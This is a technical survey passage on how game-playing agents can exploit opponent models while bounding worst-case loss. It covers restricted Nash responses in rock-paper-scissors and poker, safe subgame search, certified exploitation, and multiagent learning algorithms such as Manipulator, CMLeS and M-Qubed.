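An agent that has won nothing yet can still set a limit on its worst-case loss per round, then look for the strategy that earns the most from its opponent within that limit. Repeating the calculation for every limit gives a curve of the strategy's gain against its exploitability. Gain is the expected reward above the value of the game if the opponent behaves as the agent's model predicts.

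### The curve in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the model predicts (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the rock-heavy mixture used earlier. The best response is to always play paper, which earns 0.25 a round against that mixture but loses 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors.

A simple compromise is to play paper with probability q and uniformly otherwise. The gain and the exploitability are then both proportional to q. An agent that permits a loss of 0.2 a round can set q to 0.2 and play (4/15, 7/15, 4/15), for a gain of 0.05.

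The best 0.2-safe strategy is (1/3, 8/15, 2/15), and it gains 0.10. It shifts probability to paper only from scissors, the action that loses to this opponent. It leaves rock at 1/3 because rock beats the scissors an opponent would use to punish too much paper. This strategy loses 0.2 against either constant paper or constant scissors, whereas the simple mixture loses only to scissors and so leaves part of its permitted loss unused.

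| Permitted loss | Gain from mixing in paper | Best safe strategy | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | (1/3, 8/15, 2/15) | 0.10 |
| 1/3 | 0.083 | (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | (1/5, 4/5, 0) | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.25 |

The curve bends at a permitted loss of 1/3, where the agent has no probability left to move away from scissors. Permitting another 0.1 of loss adds 0.05 to the gain before the bend, but only 0.0125 after it.

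### The restricted Nash response

A small linear program finds these strategies in rock-paper-scissors, but the same approach is impractical in even moderately large games. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) change the game instead of constraining the strategy. At the start of each round, a chance event hidden from the agent decides whether the opponent must follow the model (with probability p) or may play freely. The agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game is called a restricted Nash response. With p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Any method for solving large games can compute a restricted Nash response.

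If m is the model and v the value of the game, the agent's strategy x maximises

p × u(x, m) + (1 − p) × (v − exploitability of x).

For any p above 0, a restricted Nash response x earns the most against the model that any strategy can at its level of exploitability, so it lies on the curve. This is because x maximizes the formula, and a strategy that earned more against the model without being more exploitable would score higher than x.

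The formula also limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy scores at least v, so x must too, and rearranging gives

exploitability ≤ gain × p/(1 − p).

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) point out this link in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. With p = 1/2, the agent never risks more than it stands to gain if the model is right.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response is uniform play for p below 2/3, (1/3, 2/3, 0) for p between 2/3 and 8/9, and constant paper above that. These three strategies are the corners of the curve. The strategies between two corners appear only at the exact p where the corners tie, but the agent can reach them by mixing the two. Playing (1/3, 2/3, 0) 60% of the time and uniformly 40% of the time gives the best 0.2-safe strategy.

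### Tests in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit hold'em. They grouped similar hands to shrink the game from about 9 × 10¹⁷ states to 6.5 × 10⁹, after which each response took less than a day to compute. They built two counter-strategies to each of seven poker programs. One was a best response to the program's observed betting frequencies. The other was a restricted Nash response, with p chosen to make its exploitability in the simplified game about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The results below are also in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 on this scale. The averages cover all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy.

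| Target program | Best response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response against target | Restricted response, average | Near-equilibrium strategy against target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
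| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

The best responses were brittle. Every one aimed at another program lost to A60, even though A60 is a very weak program. The restricted responses kept most of the best responses' winnings against five of the seven targets and rarely lost much to other programs. They kept only about 27% against the two weakest programs, because the limit of 100 ruled out the most profitable strategies.

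The near-equilibrium strategy averaged 56, and only four of the seven restricted responses did better. A restricted response is therefore mainly useful when the agent has some idea which opponent it faces. In another test, a bandit algorithm chose among four counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two competition programs that had not been used to build them, the restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy, while the best responses did poorly.

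### Models built from uneven data

Using a single p treats every part of the model as equally reliable, but an agent sees its opponent's early decisions in almost every hand and some later ones hardly ever. Johanson and Bowling (2009) demonstrate the problem in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, using a model in which the opponent calls in any situation where they had not observed it. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p made the response more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent. Hands that the opponent had played against a copy of itself were no use, because such games never reach many of the relevant situations.

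Their data-biased response sets a separate probability, for each information set, that the opponent follows the model. One version increases this probability linearly from zero with no observations to a chosen maximum at ten. In situations the agent has never observed, it assumes the opponent can choose the most damaging play, so it plays cautiously. With only 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the responses gained little, but they also became only slightly more exploitable as long as the maximum stayed below 1. The method could also use the self-play data. A cruder version that relied on the model after a single observation still overfitted.

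The proof for restricted Nash responses relies on a single p for the whole hand, so it doesn't carry over directly. Johanson and Bowling instead argue that if the probability is n/(s + n) after n observations, the response maximises expected reward under the least favourable of a set of prior beliefs about the opponent, where s limits how strong those beliefs may be.

### Games too large to solve at once

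An agent that updates its model after every hand can't spend a day computing each response. Programs for large games usually compute a strategy for the whole game in advance, called a blueprint, and then recalculate only the part they reach, called a subgame.

This is harder with hidden cards. If the agent assumes it knows how likely the opponent is to hold each hand, the opponent can play differently earlier in the game and reach this point with other hands. Safe search methods therefore require the new strategy to do well against every hand the opponent might hold.

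Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, combine the two aims. Their Safe Exploitation Search maximises

α × (average improvement over the opponent's likely hands) + (1 − α) × (smallest improvement for any hand).

With about ten seconds of processor time per round, Safe Exploitation Search was much less exploitable than a restricted Nash response for the whole game that had 190 seconds, and it won about as much. It also performs well when its model is slightly inaccurate. In one test, raising α from 0 to 1 made a variant that used the model's predictions for the rest of the hand 33 times as exploitable, and the variant went from winning to losing. Safe Exploitation Search became less than twice as exploitable and kept winning.

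Its guarantee is weaker than these results. The bound on the added exploitability is proportional to 2/(1 − (2τ + 1)α), where τ is the largest relative difference between the estimated probability of a hand and its equilibrium probability. If the model makes some hand twice as likely as in equilibrium, τ is at least 1. The bound at α = 0.3 is then at least ten times as large as it would be without exploitation, and for α ≥ 1/3 the theorem gives no bound. The guarantee is therefore weakest against the opponents furthest from equilibrium, who are often the most profitable to exploit.

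#### Adaptation safety

Ge and colleagues use a different limit, adaptation safety, which requires only that the exploiting strategy be no more exploitable than the blueprint. In their example, a blueprint for rock-paper-scissors is (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which loses 1/4 a round to an opponent who always plays scissors. Switching to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) wins 1/4 a round and is equally exploitable. The agent could do better with (7/12, 1/12, 1/3), which wins 1/2 a round at the same exploitability. Under this standard, an agent with a uniform blueprint could not adapt.

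Their search maximises the average improvement over the opponent's likely hands while ensuring that no hand is worth more to a best-responding opponent than it was against the blueprint. An inaccurate model of the opponent can therefore reduce the gain but not the safety. The practical version replaces this condition with a penalty of size β, and the resulting strategy's exploitability may exceed the blueprint's by up to the range of rewards divided by β. In Leduc poker and a larger hold'em game, the strategies were less exploitable than the blueprint whatever the error in the model. In Leduc, a search based on restricted Nash responses earned more when the model was nearly right, but its results worsened quickly as the error grew.

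#### Mistakes beyond the search depth

Both methods use the model only to estimate which hands the opponent holds, and assume perfect play from then on. This protects them from bad predictions, but they also fail to exploit most of the opponent's mistakes. In experiments by Milec and colleagues in Leduc poker, Safe Exploitation Search gained only slightly more than the best equilibrium strategy. In a game without hidden information, it cannot exploit any opponent.

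Milec and colleagues apply the restricted Nash response within the search, with the opponent following the model with probability p up to the search depth. Standard safe search relies on the assumption that the agent's strategy never gets worse, but exploiting an opponent means accepting a larger worst-case loss, which must then be measured during the search. In a small example where the true worst case is −3, two standard methods give −3.5 and −2. Keeping the whole path from the start of the game in the calculation corrects this error, which is manageable in poker but impractical in long games such as Stratego.

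A search that assumes perfect play beyond its depth can still miss an obvious weakness in the opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* gives the example of a game of Battleships with one single-cell ship on a 2 × 2 board, against an opponent who always shoots at the top-left cell last. Hiding the ship in that cell wins every time. A search that looked one or two of the opponent's moves ahead scored only 0.25, the value of the game, because it assumed the opponent would shoot sensibly after that.

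The paper's method gives each player a small portfolio of complete strategies to choose from when the search reaches its depth limit. In the branch where the opponent must follow the model, the opponent keeps following it past that limit instead of choosing from a portfolio. This change did better in every comparison, at every depth. In Leduc poker, it earned 2.3 instead of 1 per hand against an opponent who was passive in the first betting round and reckless in the second. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, it improved earnings only slightly, from 2.48 to 2.54.

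The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. The method provably finds a restricted Nash response only if the portfolios contain every pure strategy worth considering, which would mean about 10²⁵ strategies in a medium-sized game of Battleships. With two strategies in the agent's portfolio for Leduc, the search could not find an unexploitable strategy even when it was set to look for one.

### Uncertainty about the model, and games that are not zero-sum

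Another way to be careful is to build uncertainty into the opponent model. In *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang, Boularias and colleagues, 2011), the agent keeps a set of all the strategies that are reasonably consistent with the opponent's past actions. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the set contains it with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent plays the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff against the strategies in this set. The set shrinks as data accumulate.

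If the opponent's actions match (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) exactly and δ is 0.05, uniform play remains in the set for about 240 rounds, so the agent has no reason to depart from it. After that, the agent approaches a best response, and its total regret against a fixed opponent grows only as √(T ln T). But δ covers only errors due to limited data. An opponent that plays too much rock for a long time and then switches can exploit the agent until a statistical test detects the change, and nothing limits the loss per round until then.

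In a general-sum game, an opponent pursuing its own reward may behave quite differently from one trying to hurt the agent. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) therefore uses two separate parameters, w and r. Its method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, assumes that the opponent follows a prediction with probability w and otherwise best-responds to the agent's strategy. The agent maximises its expected reward under that assumption while guaranteeing itself at least its security value minus r. It solves a linear program for each action the opponent might choose as its best response, then takes the best result.

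In Chicken, if r = 0.25 and the opponent is predicted to yield, an agent using this method always dares. It earns 1 if the opponent yields and 0 if the opponent has also committed to daring. With r = 0, the agent always yields. The safety setting thus limits what the agent can lose by bullying, but the method does not discourage bullying.

### Checking each strategy before playing it

All the restricted methods need someone to choose p, and a value that is harmless against one opponent can be dangerous against another. In Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), the agent chooses p during play and checks the result each time. The method works in three steps.

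**Detecting deviations.** The agent groups similar decisions, such as all those in which the opponent holds a weak hand and faces a raise. Leduc poker has 12 groups, with 30 action frequencies between them. For each frequency, the agent maintains a confidence sequence, an interval that narrows with each observation and stays valid however often the agent checks it. With an ordinary confidence interval, an agent that keeps checking will eventually see a false alarm. Under some simplifying assumptions about how the agent attributes actions to hidden cards, the chance that any of the 30 sequences ever gives a false alarm is at most 5%.

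The agent counts a deviation as real only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. It then builds a cautious model of the opponent from the end of the interval nearest to equilibrium. For example, if equilibrium players raise 30% of the time and the interval for this opponent runs from 45% to 60%, the model uses 45%, which is 15 percentage points above equilibrium. Everywhere else, the model uses equilibrium play.

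At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent computes data-biased responses to this model at levels of p between 0 and 0.9. It starts from its current level and moves down if the response is too exploitable. Otherwise, it tries at most two levels higher.

Before playing a candidate, the agent finds the complete strategy's exploitability, B, by computing an exact best response to it. The agent plays the candidate only if B is within a fixed budget, here 0.15 chips per hand. Its expected reward is then at least v − B against every opponent, including one that knows the strategy. This bound holds even if the model is bad, though a bad model can reduce the agent's winnings. In Leduc poker, the check takes 3 milliseconds, while computing the candidate takes 6.6 seconds. The agent uses a computed approximation to v, and any error in it adds to the permitted loss.

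#### Results in Leduc poker

Li and Huang tested six methods on 24 opponents. Twelve opponents had one or two blatant weaknesses, and the other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The "yes-or-no gate" plays an equilibrium strategy, tests possible weaknesses in one hand out of ten, and switches to a full best response once its winnings confirm a weakness. The table shows gains in chips per hand over the last fifth of each match and omits the equilibrium strategy, whose gain is zero by definition.

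| Method | Average gain | Opponents exploited | Opponents it lost to overall | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 24 | 0 | 6.11 |
| Yes-or-no gate | 0.034 | 11 | 3 | not certified |
| Best response to the model in half the hands, equilibrium in the rest | 0.227 | 13 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0 | 0.143 |
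| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0 | 0.150 |

CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate and never exceeded its budget. The simple mixture gained slightly more but reached 13.6 times the budget. Both used the same model, so the difference comes from how they responded to it. Against a nearly perfect opponent, many actions are almost equally good, and a best response always chooses the same one in a given situation, which makes it extremely exploitable. The restricted response avoids this. In a separate calculation with a perfect model of an opponent who calls too often, p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

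The restricted response with a constant p did nearly as well as CS-RNR and stayed within the budget. Most of the advantage over the gate therefore seems to come from using a partial response, and relatively little from adjusting p. But the constant p stayed within the budget by luck. On a smaller set of opponents, p = 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65%, and an agent without the check would have had no warning.

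#### The audits

Li and Huang also played CS-RNR against three kinds of opponent designed to defeat it: one that best-responded to every new strategy, one that feigned a weakness and then punished the agent for exploiting it, and one that played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. Over 36,000 hands of Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a larger Leduc game with five ranks, the agent's expected loss never exceeded its certificate by more than the permitted numerical error of 0.005. In Leduc poker, the agent lost 0.009 chips per hand to the opponent that feigned a weakness, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25.

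The proof rules out violations, so the audits mainly test whether the program implements the method correctly. They also left much of the budget untested, since no certificate in the Leduc audits exceeded 0.069.

#### Too little evidence in short matches

CS-RNR captured only 18% of what a best response to the true strategies would have won, largely because it often could not confirm that an opponent was making mistakes. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference, but an 800-hand match provides 40 to 155 per group. With a detector better suited to long matches, CS-RNR exploited one of the twelve slightly deviating opponents after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. Even then, it lost about 0.002 chips per hand to two of the opponents it tried to exploit.

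In the five-rank game, the corresponding numbers were zero, one and four out of twelve. The average gain after 5,000 hands was 0.007 chips per hand, whereas a best response would have won 0.38. Three opponents had weaknesses worth at least 1.30 chips per hand, but only in a situation that seldom arose, and CS-RNR won nothing from them in 800 hands.

#### What the certificate covers

The certificate requires an exact best response, which limits the method to small games. The Leduc game has 288 information sets, and the five-rank version has 780. Li and Huang hope to use approximate best responses in full-size poker. The learned attackers used on Go and poker programs would not be enough, because they give only a lower bound on exploitability and a certificate needs an upper bound.

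The budget also applies to each hand separately. An opponent that always finds the best reply could win an expected 0.15 chips per hand from the agent, or 120 chips over 800 hands and 750 over 5,000, with no limit on the total. An agent that risks only its past winnings limits its total loss but must wait for the opponent's mistakes before taking risks. CS-RNR can take risks as soon as it has enough evidence, but if that evidence is misleading, it has the same budget to lose again in the next hand.

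## Combining guarantees against different kinds of opponent

An agent often doesn't know what kind of opponent it will face. Ideally it would best-respond to simple opponents, reach a good outcome with copies of itself and stay safe against everyone else. Several researchers have tried to build one algorithm with proven guarantees in all three cases. Most of these algorithms identify the kind of opponent, then switch to a strategy that suits it.

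### Rationality and convergence

Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two early criteria for learning algorithms, rationality and convergence. Rationality requires that if the other players settle on stationary strategies (the same mixed strategy every round), the learner settles on a best response. Convergence requires the learner to settle on a stationary strategy. No learner can converge against every opponent without giving up rationality, so they required convergence only in self-play, where every player uses the same algorithm. An algorithm that meets both criteria reaches a Nash equilibrium in self-play.

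Their algorithm WoLF-IGA (WoLF for "win or learn fast") changes its strategy slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly. It meets both criteria in games with two players and two actions each, if it can observe the opponent's mixed strategy. *AWESOME*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, extended the result to all finite games. Their algorithm adapts to the other players while they appear stationary, and otherwise returns to an equilibrium it computed beforehand.

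Neither criterion limits what the learner can lose to an opponent that keeps changing its play. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2006) points out that a single such opponent voids both guarantees. Falling back on a precomputed equilibrium doesn't solve the problem in general-sum games. Suppose the equilibrium in Chicken is the mixed one, in which the agent yields a third of the time. While the agent plays it, an opponent that keeps changing how often it dares, but yields in only a tenth of the rounds overall, holds the agent to about 0.16 a round, below its security value of 0.25.

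Powers and colleagues also object that requiring convergence constrains how the agent plays rather than what it earns. Tit-for-tat is not a stationary strategy, yet two players who use it in the prisoner's dilemma each earn 0.6 a round, three times what they would earn at the stage game's only equilibrium.

### The criteria of Powers and Shoham

Powers and Shoham replaced these criteria with three requirements on reward. For any ε and δ, after a polynomial number of rounds and with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average reward must be at least:

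- *Targeted optimality:* V_BR − ε against any member of a chosen target class, where V_BR is the expected value of a best response to that opponent.
- *Compatibility:* V_self − ε in self-play, where V_self is the lowest reward the agent gets in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates (makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off).
- *Safety:* the security value minus ε against any opponent.

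Compatibility can require very little. In Chicken, no equilibrium Pareto-dominates another, so V_self is only 0.25, the reward of the player who always yields, and safety already guarantees that much. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is enough to satisfy compatibility. For two-player games, Powers and colleagues later strengthened the requirement by making average rewards in self-play Pareto-efficient among all outcomes of the game. Taking turns in Chicken meets this stronger requirement, but mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma does not.

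### Manipulator

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, targets stationary opponents. Their *Learning against opponents with bounded memory* introduced its successor, Manipulator, which targets opponents whose next move depends only on the last k rounds, such as tit-for-tat. Manipulator assumes that the agent knows both players' rewards.

Manipulator first tries to teach its opponent, because an agent can sometimes earn more that way than by responding to the opponent's play. In one of Powers and Shoham's examples, the row player earns 1 more from Down than from Up, whichever move the opponent makes. But an opponent that learns to expect Down plays Left, which gives the row player 2. If the row player keeps playing Up, the opponent learns to play Right, and the row player gets 3.

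The algorithm has four stages:

1. **Lead.** The agent picks a mixed strategy for itself and a target action for the opponent that together give the opponent more than its security value. If the opponent departs from the target action, the agent punishes it in the next round. The punishment is severe enough that departing for one round and then returning doesn't pay. The agent also plays every action occasionally, to see how the opponent reacts.
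2. **Test the lead.** For a further period, if the agent's average reward is more than a small tolerance below its target, it switches with some probability to a best response to what it has seen. The randomness helps when two copies meet and both try to lead, since one of them is likely to give way first.
3. **Choose.** If the opponent's behaviour is consistent with the target class, the agent plays a best response to it. If not, but leading has achieved its target, the agent keeps leading. Otherwise it plays a default best-response strategy.
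4. **Monitor.** Whenever its average reward drops more than a set tolerance below the security value, the agent plays its maximin strategy until the average recovers.

In stage 3, the agent finds its best response by counting what the opponent did after each possible sequence of k rounds, then looking for the cycle of its own actions with the highest average reward. Against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, always defecting earns 0.2 a round, alternating earns 0.5 and always cooperating earns 0.6. The agent therefore cooperates, whereas a learner that considers only stationary opponents would defect.

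Powers and Shoham prove that Manipulator meets all three criteria. They tested it on a wide range of games against eleven kinds of opponent, including a copy of itself. It had the highest average reward in nearly every type of game and did better in self-play than any other algorithm. It was weaker in adversarial games such as rock-paper-scissors, where no deal would benefit both players. These scores cover only the last 20,000 of 200,000 rounds, so they leave out what the agent lost while exploring.

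### Why the target class has to be restricted

Grim trigger is a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects forever. Suppose an agent knows that its opponent plays either grim trigger or constant cooperation. The agent should always cooperate against grim trigger, which earns it 0.6 a round, and always defect against constant cooperation, which earns it 1 a round. The two opponents behave identically until the agent defects, so the agent can distinguish them only by defecting. If the opponent is playing grim trigger, the agent can then earn no more than 0.2 in each later round.

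Choosing at random does not help. Let q be the probability that the agent ever defects against an opponent that cooperates at least until then. Both opponents do this, so q is the same against each. In the long run, the agent's expected shortfall is at least 0.4q a round against grim trigger and at least 0.4(1 − q) against the cooperator, so whatever algorithm the agent uses, its shortfall is at least 0.2 a round against one of them.

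Grim trigger needs to remember only the last round, because it can keep defecting by repeating its own last move, so limiting the opponent's memory isn't enough. Powers and Shoham offer two remedies. The first is to admit only opponents that react to the agent's actions and not to their own, or that play every action with some positive probability after every history. Either condition rules out grim trigger. The second is to lower the target to the best average payoff the agent can still achieve after an arbitrary opening sequence of moves. An agent that defects against grim trigger while exploring, and then earns 0.2 a round forever, meets this target. This guarantee is much weaker, because it ignores the damage done by early moves, which policy regret would count.

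An agent can take a long time to discover that an opponent is forgiving. Suppose that after a defection, the opponent returns to cooperation only if the agent cooperates, and then with a probability of only 1/1,000 per round. The agent has to cooperate about 1,000 times on average before it sees any difference from an opponent that always defects, and it loses 0.2 each time.

An opponent that may use the whole history of play is harder still, because no history occurs twice in one game and past play may not help predict future play. Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents*, add a more general reason for restricting the class of opponents, which is that any algorithm that tries to fully exploit one class can be exploited by another.

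### CMLeS

Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm, Convergence with Model Learning and Safety (CMLeS), targets opponents that remember at most K_max rounds. It works without being given the number of those rounds the opponents actually use.

CMLeS first checks whether it is playing against copies of itself. It plays its part of a Nash equilibrium for a while and compares everyone's action frequencies with that equilibrium. If they don't match, it plays a prearranged action K_max + 1 times in a row. The next time they don't match, it plays the same action K_max times and then a different one. A copy does the same, but a deterministic opponent whose moves depend only on the last K_max rounds cannot, because those rounds are identical before the final move in both cases and so it must make the same move. An opponent that randomises may match the pattern by chance, but repeated tests will eventually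 reveal that it isn't a copy.

Once CMLeS has ruled out copies, it keeps a separate model of the opponent for each memory length from 0 to K_max. It looks for the shortest length beyond which longer models stop making noticeably different predictions. Suppose an opponent with two actions remembers one round, and plays its first action with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7 depending on what happened in that round. A model without memory predicts one average of these probabilities, so it is off by at least 0.25 in at least one case. The bound in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) implies that about 770 observations of each case are enough to reject that model if the permitted error probability per comparison is 1%. CMLeS then treats the recent rounds as the state of a decision problem and uses R-Max, a standard reinforcement-learning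 method, to find a good reply.

Finding the true memory length greatly reduces exploration. Chakraborty and Stone used a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which the other two players defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds. They set K_max to 10. There are about a billion possible ten-round histories but only 32,768 five-round ones. CMLeS found the right length in about 2,000 rounds and played nearly optimally within 20,000. PCM(A), a successor to Manipulator that has to visit all the ten-round histories, was still exploring at random at that point. Chakraborty and Stone acknowledge in the 2013 article that the theory requires too many observations to be practical. In that article's experiments, CMLeS accepted an estimate after only 20 observations, so the experiments do not test the version of the algorithm that the proof covers.

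#### Two statements of safety

In the 2010 proceedings, Chakraborty and Stone wrote that CMLeS converges to its maximin strategy against any opponent that it cannot approximate as having a memory of at most K_max rounds. They made one exception, for an opponent that knows CMLeS's decision function exactly and can plan to fool it. This is a large exception for a guarantee against exploitation, because an opponent that knows the learning rule is the most likely to exploit it.

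The proof also had a flaw that did not depend on such an opponent. Chakraborty and Stone explain in a corrected version of the paper that CMLeS could settle on a short-memory model that described the opponent badly, and then earn less than its security value indefinitely. In the corrected algorithm, the agent periodically compares its average reward with its security value. If the average is more than ε below that value, the agent plays its maximin strategy until the average is close enough. The corrected guarantee holds with high probability against all other opponents, without the earlier exception. The 2013 article gives a similar guarantee, with a final margin of 2ε.

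The repair works even if the agent has misclassified its opponent, because the agent only has to know its own rewards. But recovery can be slow, since maximin play guarantees only the security value and may never win back what the agent has lost. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent has averaged 0.05 below its security value for 10,000 rounds, a loss of 500 points. Against a hostile opponent, it needs another 40,000 rounds of maximin play to bring its average loss down to 0.01 a round.

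### Security, coordination and cooperation

Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, drop the requirement of a best response and ask whether the agent gets a fair share. Their benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over their security values. In Chicken this is taking turns, which gives each player 0.625. They define a player's level of compromise as

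(average reward − security value + 1) / (bargaining value − security value + 1).

In Chicken, a player that takes turns scores 1, a bully scores 1.27 and its victim scores 0.73. Crandall and Goodrich set three criteria. Security requires a long-run average payoff of at least the security value in every game, against every opponent. Coordination requires a score of nearly 1 in games where the players' interests coincide, and cooperation requires the same in games where they conflict. The coordination and cooperation criteria apply only with a chosen class of partners.

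Their algorithm, M-Qubed, takes the other player's actions as input but not its rewards, which Manipulator requires. It estimates the value of each action after each recent outcome, starting from the highest possible values so that it will try risky cooperation. It also keeps a running total of how far its rewards fall short of the security value. As this loss approaches a fixed limit L, M-Qubed follows a cautious rule with probability (loss/L)¹⁰, which is 0.1% at half the limit and 35% at nine tenths of it. Once the loss reaches L, M-Qubed plays its maximin strategy forever, so a run of bad early rounds can prevent it from later cooperating with a willing partner.

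Crandall and Goodrich entered M-Qubed in tournaments with 16 other learning algorithms. Each pair played 300,000 rounds of each of twelve games, with rewards between 0 and 1. M-Qubed had the highest overall average, 0.616, ahead of 0.600 for the runner-up. In a second type of tournament, successful algorithms became more common over 1,000 generations, and M-Qubed ended with the largest average share of the population, 34.2%. Its results varied a lot between games:

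| Game | Highest average | M-Qubed's average | M-Qubed's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.600 | 0.600 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.301 | 0.301 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.679 | 0.620 | 3 |
| Chicken | 0.920 | 0.763 | 8 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 0.941 | 0.800 | 10 |
| Coordination game | 0.938 | 0.666 | 11 |

The winning score in the prisoner's dilemma is much closer to the 0.2 for mutual defection than to the 0.6 for mutual cooperation, so even the best learner seldom found a cooperative partner. In random constant-sum games with up to five actions, M-Qubed's population share eventually fell to zero. It kept losing a small amount, within its limit L, to the best no-regret learners, which put it behind once the weaker algorithms had died out.

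### Finite-time and limiting guarantees

The proofs differ in when their guarantees take effect.

| Algorithm | Target opponents | Copies of itself | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoLF-IGA, AWESOME | Best response in the limit (stationary opponents) | Equilibrium in the limit | No guarantee |
| MetaStrategy | Within ε after finitely many rounds (stationary opponents) | Within ε after finitely many rounds | Within ε after finitely many rounds |
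| Manipulator | Within ε after finitely many rounds (memory of k rounds) | Within ε after finitely many rounds | Within ε after finitely many rounds |
| CMLeS (2013) | Within 5ε after finitely many rounds, once it has ruled out copies (memory up to K_max) | Equilibrium in the limit | Within 2ε after some finite number of rounds |
| M-Qubed | Tests only | Tests only | Limited total loss at any time |

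"Finitely many" rounds can be an enormous number. Manipulator's training period grows with the number of possible k-round histories and with 1/λ, where λ is the lowest probability that the opponent gives to any action. For PCM(A), Powers and colleagues give a worst case of (1/λ)^N, where N is the number of histories. With two players, two actions each and λ = 0.05, this is 160,000 for a memory of one round and about 7 × 10²⁰ for two rounds. The bound for CMLeS's model-learning part grows as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 128.

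In practice these algorithms often learn much faster. Powers and colleagues tested PCM(S), a version for stationary opponents, in four-player games. Over the last tenth of each game, it averaged 0.259 in games of 5,000 rounds and 0.272 in games of 200,000. This is encouraging for play against ordinary opponents, but an exploiter would look for cases where the algorithm learns slowly.

The safety guarantees also differ in whether they limit average or total loss. An agent that may average 0.01 below its security value can lose 100 points over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 points over a million. With three actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Hedge loses at most about 741 points in expectation over a million rounds. Crandall and Goodrich state M-Qubed's security as a property of the limit, but their proof also shows that the expected total loss never exceeds L plus one round's security value, however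 long the game lasts.

### Safe learners yield to bullies

In Chicken, safety requires an agent to give in to a committed bully, because daring back earns it nothing. To average at least 0.25 − ε, the agent has to yield in at least a fraction 1 − 4ε of the rounds, so the bully averages at least 1 − 4ε. With ε = 0.01, the bully averages at least 0.96 out of a possible 1.

Powers and colleagues conclude that two safe algorithms can never be best responses to each other in Chicken, because either player would do better by always daring. They reply that an opponent who knows the algorithm may use this knowledge to coordinate with it and, correctly, that the security value still protects the agent in adversarial games. But in Chicken, the players would coordinate on the outcome preferred by the one who always dares.

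The experiments show the same effect. MetaStrategy always yielded to an opponent that committed to its own best mixed strategy. Manipulator did better than most, but in the prisoner's dilemma and a game related to Chicken it earned less than a simpler algorithm that leads and never explores. The simpler algorithm signalled its strategy more clearly and waited longer for its opponents to give in. M-Qubed did worst in games that reward bullying. In Crandall and Goodrich's version of Chicken, the winner averaged 0.920. Mutual yielding gives only 0.84, so the winner must have dared against a yielding partner in about half its rounds or more.

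S++, a later algorithm from Crandall's work, is open to bullying for a similar reason. *Learning in Repeated Games* (2014) describes it as combining several opponent models with aspiration learning, in which the agent looks for a strategy that earns the payoff it currently treats as achievable. S++ has a set of "experts", which include various equilibrium strategies and a simple learning algorithm. It selects an expert that could meet its current aspiration level, follows it for several rounds, then adjusts that level according to the average reward it received. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) compared 25 algorithms across two-player, two-action games. Only S++ was among the best on all six measures at every game length.

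No expert can earn more than 0.25 a round against a partner that always dares in Chicken. These low rewards reduce S++'s aspiration level until yielding meets it, and S++ then has little reason to try anything else. The partner therefore earns 1 a round. The same tendency to stay with a satisfactory arrangement is valuable with a cooperative partner. In Crandall and colleagues' experiments with people, a version of S++ that could also exchange messages rarely abandoned mutual cooperation once it was established. Many of the human players did abandon it, and they nearly always earned less as a result.

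To take away the bully's reward, DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm LAFF adds non-exploitability to the list of criteria.

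## Removing an opponent's incentive to exploit the learner

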